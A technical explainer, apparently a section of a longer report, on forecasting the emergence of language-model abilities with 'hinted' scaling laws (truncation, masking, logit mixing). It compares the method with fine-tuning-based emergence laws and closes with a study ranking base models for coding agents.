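Fine-tuning is only one way to raise a weak model's score above the floor. A forecaster could instead make the test easier by an adjustable amount, measure small models at several settings, and extrapolate to the setting with no help. Van Adrichem and colleagues described this general approach in November 2026. They treat the emergence law as one case of it, in which the adjustable help is the amount of fine-tuning data.

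They call the amount of help the hint level, H, and set three conditions for a useful hint. The test must be the original one when H = 0, a model's score must rise with H along some simple curve, and the score at any fixed H must rise predictably with scale.

### Three kinds of hint

Truncation puts the first part of a correct worked solution in the prompt, so at H = 0.3 the prompt contains the first 30%. Masking hides randomly chosen words throughout the solution, and H is the share of words left visible. For both, the team removed the final answer so that models could not copy it.

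Giving a hint differs from adding solved examples to a prompt, which barely moved the MMLU elbow when Snell and colleagues tried it. Those examples solve other questions, whereas a hint provides part of the solution to the question being asked.

Very weak models may be unable to use a written solution, so the third kind of hint, logit mixing, uses a stronger "teacher" model that is given the solution. A language model gives every candidate token a raw score, called a logit, and converts these scores into probabilities. Logit mixing adds H times the teacher's logits to the logits of the model under test. Suppose the weak model gives the right token a logit of 1 and a wrong one 3, while the teacher gives them 5 and 1. If these are the only candidates, the right token has a probability of 12% at H = 0, 50% at H = 0.5 and 88% at H = 1. The two models must share a vocabulary for the addition to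 make sense.

### One formula for scale and help

To make a forecast, the team fits one formula to the scores of all the small models at all hint levels:

score = max(F, S₀ + (S₁ − S₀) · σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃))

C is the base-10 logarithm of training compute (or of the number of parameters), and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. F is the floor, S₁ is the ceiling, and S₀ is the level where the S-curve starts. If S₀ is below F, scores stay flat until the curve rises past the floor, so the formula has a corner like the hinge's.

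Inside the brackets, the effects of help and scale add together. In an invented example, the floor and S₀ are 0, the ceiling is 1, β₁ = 2, β₂ = 8 and β₃ = −47.

| Training compute (FLOPs) | No hint | H = 0.5 | H = 0.75 | H = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 0.01% | 0.7% | 4.7% | 26.9% |
| 10²⁰ | 0.09% | 4.7% | 26.9% | 73.1% |
| 10²³ | 26.9% | | | |

The two small models' unhinted scores are too close to zero to show a trend. But in the hinted scores, ten times more compute has the same effect as raising H by 0.25. A model with 10²³ FLOPs has a thousand times the compute of the one with 10²⁰, which is equivalent to raising H by 0.75, so without a hint it should score what the smaller model scores at H = 0.75.

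The emergence law has a counterpart for nearly every part of this formula.

| | Emergence law | Hinted scaling law |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of a model | Pretraining loss | Logarithm of compute or parameters |
| Amount of help | Fine-tuning examples, D | Hint level, H |
| Effect of help on the threshold | Follows a power of log D | Proportional to H |
| Scores past the threshold | Straight line, no upper limit | S-curve up to a ceiling |
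| Setting that stands for no help | D0, a chosen number of examples | H = 0, the original test |
| Forecast | Loss at which scores start to rise | Score at any scale |
| Fitted constants | 5, or 6 with Δ | 6 |

Hint levels run continuously down to zero, which is the original test. The forecaster can therefore measure the no-help setting directly, without choosing a D0 to stand for it. This advantage over fine-tuning is limited because weak models score at the floor when the hint level H is low. Most of the information still comes from high hint levels.

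The forecast therefore relies on hints substituting for compute at the same rate everywhere. The emergence law allows the effect of extra data to be nonlinear, through α, but the hinted law requires the effect of hints to be linear. Van Adrichem and colleagues checked this by drawing lines of equal score on a graph of scale against hint level, which should be straight and parallel if the rate is constant. They mostly are, but under masking the lines flatten near the floor for the smaller models in their main test.

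### A forecast across a thousandfold gap

That test uses Delphi, an open suite of models built for scaling research. Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the model card for one of them, describes a single recipe that sets the design and training of a model for any budget from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOPs. Marin forecast the final loss of the largest model, which has 25 billion parameters, to within 0.2% using 1/300 of the compute needed to train it. Scores were harder to forecast because they stay near chance below about 10²¹ FLOPs, so Marin had to use other developers' models to relate smoother measures to scores.

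Van Adrichem and colleagues tested Delphi models at 12 compute budgets on the first 256 test problems of GSM8K. Without hints, every model below 10²² FLOPs scored between 0.5% and 2%. With half the words of the solution visible, every model at or above 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs scored above 7%. Showing a truncated solution helped less, and models below 10²² FLOPs scored at most 12% even when the prompt contained the whole solution except the answer.

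Logit mixing gave the best forecast. Delphi uses the Llama 3 tokenizer, so Llama 3.1 8B could serve as the teacher. A curve fitted to the hinted scores of models trained with at most 10²⁰ FLOPs predicted the 10²³-FLOP model's score of 25.9% to within 3 percentage points. An ordinary S-curve fitted to the same models' unhinted scores was 13 points too low, and adding models up to 10²² FLOPs reduced the error only to 12 points. When the team repeated the hinted forecast with nine sets of small models, the average error was 3.3 points. The largest error was 6.6 points, when the strongest model in the fit had 0.03% of the target's compute.

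Without the repeated training runs mentioned earlier, that average rises to 10.2 points. Repeating runs is more practical here than for OpenLLaMA because the models in the fit are so small. Even 20 runs of 10²⁰ FLOPs each would take only 2% of the target's compute. The target is still a single run, so nobody knows how much a second run's result would differ from 25.9%.

The simpler hints were less reliable on their own. When the target had more than ten times the compute of the models in the fit, masking's forecasts were much too low and truncation's were much too high. The team averages the two, which works well on Delphi because the errors cancel, though there is no obvious reason they should cancel on every test.

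### Results on other model families

The team also tried the averaged forecast on finished models: Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 on AIME, and Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 on part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions. With the Delphi results included, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3. The hinted forecast was more accurate than the ordinary S-curve for the largest model in 17 of 19 comparisons. In the comparison with the largest gap, the S-curve fitted to the two smallest Qwen2.5 models predicted a score close to 100% for the 32-billion-parameter version, which scored 12%. The hinted forecast was off by 3.0 points.

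The S-curve is an easy method to beat, however, because almost any curve fits a row of scores near zero. A guess that the largest Qwen2.5 model would also score zero would have missed by 12 points, compared with 88 for the S-curve. The largest Qwen3 model scored about 11% on Humanity's Last Exam, so the error from guessing zero there would have been smaller than the S-curve's median error. For Qwen2.5, hints still reduce the error by 9 points compared with guessing zero, but that is much less than their 85-point improvement over the S-curve.

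Only the Delphi family follows a single training recipe, and Van Adrichem and colleagues say they cannot tell how much of the error on the other families comes from differences between the models. Their main results also leave out combinations of family and test on which every model scores zero, because predicting those scores would be trivial. Including them would have shown how often the method wrongly predicts emergence. The tests of the emergence law do not show this either.

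One alternative is to forecast a smooth measure first and then convert it into a score. The team tried this on Delphi, using bits per byte on the worked solutions. When fitted only to the small models, the method predicted a score near zero at every scale and missed by 16 to 24 points. Bits per byte showed a visible trend across these models, but their scores were all near zero, so they gave little information about how to convert one into the other. Adding 11 stronger models from outside the suite fixed the conversion step, but the forecasts were still poor because near the threshold a small error in bits per byte becomes a large error in the score.

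### When help tells the forecaster nothing

A smooth rise in scores does not prove that a hint is useful. Suppose the testing software supplied the correct answer in a share *H* of cases and used the model's own answer in the rest. A model that scores *a* without help would then score *H* + (1 − *H*)*a*. At *H* = 0.5, every model that scores zero without help would score 50%, however far it is from the threshold.

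Van Adrichem and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the hinted score depends only on the hint level and the unhinted score, hints cannot improve the best possible forecast, because the forecaster could have calculated the hinted scores without running the test. Hints can improve the forecast only if they produce different scores for models that have the same unhinted score.

On MMLU, fine-tuning raises the accuracy of some chance-level checkpoints but not others. But the part of this gain that Δ accounts for doesn't show how close a checkpoint is to the threshold, because every checkpoint can learn the most common answer.

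When hints were given by logit mixing on Qwen2.5, smaller models even outscored larger ones at intermediate hint levels. The smaller models had weaker preferences between tokens, so the same H gave the teacher more influence over them. At H = 1, when the teacher and the model it was helping preferred different tokens, the teacher's choice ranked first after mixing 51% of the time with the 0.5-billion-parameter model and 37% with the 7-billion one. Rescaling the teacher's logits largely corrected the order of the models and cut the forecast error from 6.4 to 4.8 points, but the team chose this correction after seeing the problem and tested it only on AIME.

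### Hints against fine-tuning

Van Adrichem and colleagues compare their hints with repeated attempts, with a method based on bits per byte and with supplying answers at random, but not with fine-tuning. The results for hints and fine-tuning therefore come from different models and use different measures of error, and GSM8K is the only test used for both.

The hinted forecast still reached much further, covering a thousandfold gap in compute, whereas the emergence law's longest lead was 4.3-fold. These figures aren't directly comparable, because a lead is measured only to the first model with the ability. Delphi scores begin to rise above the floor at about 10²² FLOPs, so the hinted forecast's lead from 10²⁰ is about 100-fold. At the current growth rate of training compute, that is nearly three years of warning, compared with less than one for the emergence law.

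A forecast of the score is also more informative than a forecast of the threshold, since a developer usually wants to know how good a model will be. But an error in percentage points is a poor measure of how well a method locates a threshold. The ordinary S-curve that was 13 points too low on Delphi still predicted a score of about 13%, far above the floor, so it correctly predicted that the largest model would have the ability.

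Hints have so far worked on problems with open answers, and Van Adrichem and colleagues excluded multiple-choice questions from their sample of Humanity's Last Exam. But three of the four main tests of the emergence law (MMLU, CommonsenseQA and CoLA) let a model guess from a short list. CoLA also has no obvious equivalent of half a worked solution, because readers recognise a sentence as good or bad English without working through steps. The evidence for fine-tuning is stronger on these tasks.

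Fine-tuning needs a training set, often with thousands of examples, while truncation and masking need a correct solution to each test problem, and AIME has only 30 problems a year. GSM8K comes with solutions. For the other two tests, the team had frontier models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 write ten correct solutions per problem, then had a model rewrite them without the answer. This is convenient for testing the method on older models, but people would have to write the solutions for a task that no existing model can do. For a dangerous ability, those solutions would be as sensitive as a training set.

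With hints, the forecaster doesn't have to choose learning rates or draw subsets, and the results don't depend on which training examples a subset happens to contain. But hints may not save much compute. For each Delphi model below the largest, the team sampled 384 answers to each of the 256 problems, which is about 50 million tokens if every answer reaches the 512-token limit. Generating a token takes about a third as much arithmetic as training on one. Fine-tuning processes about 22 million tokens per checkpoint, by the earlier estimate for GSM8K, so the two methods use similar amounts of compute even before counting the tokens in the prompts.

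For safety work, hinted scores are also less informative than fine-tuning results about what people can already get a weak model to do. A model that succeeds only when the prompt contains half the solution is of little use to someone who doesn't have the solution.

### Choosing base models for coding agents

Developers face a related problem when they choose which base model to turn into an agent, because base models often cannot operate the tools an agent needs. Some developers fine-tune the models to assess their potential. While training a 30-billion-parameter model, SII and Xinxu AI judged checkpoints partly by small fine-tuning runs (*No Second Run*, 2026). Scores before fine-tuning sometimes seemed to have stopped improving while scores after fine-tuning were still rising.

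In *Before They Can Solve*, Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026) used a kind of hint instead. The NVIDIA-led team first ran six base models without help on SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked version of SWE-bench. Five solved nothing, and the sixth solved 20.2%, even though its finished version does worse than those of three of the other models.

The team then collected successful attempts by frontier models and replayed them step by step, running the project's tests after each step to find the first code change that made the tests pass. They gave each base model everything before that change and measured how much probability the model assigned to it, whether the model could pick it out of four options, and whether any of several attempts to continue from there passed the tests.

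They compared ten base models with their finished versions using rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. When calculated on attempts from DeepSWE, a separate coding test, the three measures had correlations of 0.964, 0.867 and 0.951 with the finished models' scores on SWE-bench Verified. HumanEval, which asks for short standalone functions, had a correlation of −0.394.

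Ten models are a small sample, and their finished versions score from 38.8% to 80.6%, so even a rough measure could rank them almost correctly. APTBench, an older test of base models, reached 0.879 with its software questions, although Yu and colleagues judged 43% of the questions they audited from it to be invalid. The finished versions also come from different developers with different training methods, so the team gave three of the base models identical fine-tuning. Those three then scored 28.5%, 53.1% and 61.2%, the same order as the developers' finished versions and as all three measures taken on a third set of coding tasks. Some of the measures agreed less well when the team took the attempts from other tests.

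The study ranks existing models and does not extrapolate to larger ones. But it suggests a way to forecast long tasks, where fine-tuning may leave no visible shift. Van Adrichem and colleagues propose replaying part of a successful attempt as a hint for agents, and the share replayed could serve as H. In the earlier example, the model almost never completed all four steps of the job. If a replay supplies the first three, the model succeeds 10% or 20% of the time, which is easy to measure. A forecaster would still need successful attempts to replay. Yu and colleagues took theirs from GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, but for an ability that no model has yet, people would have to carry out the task themselves.
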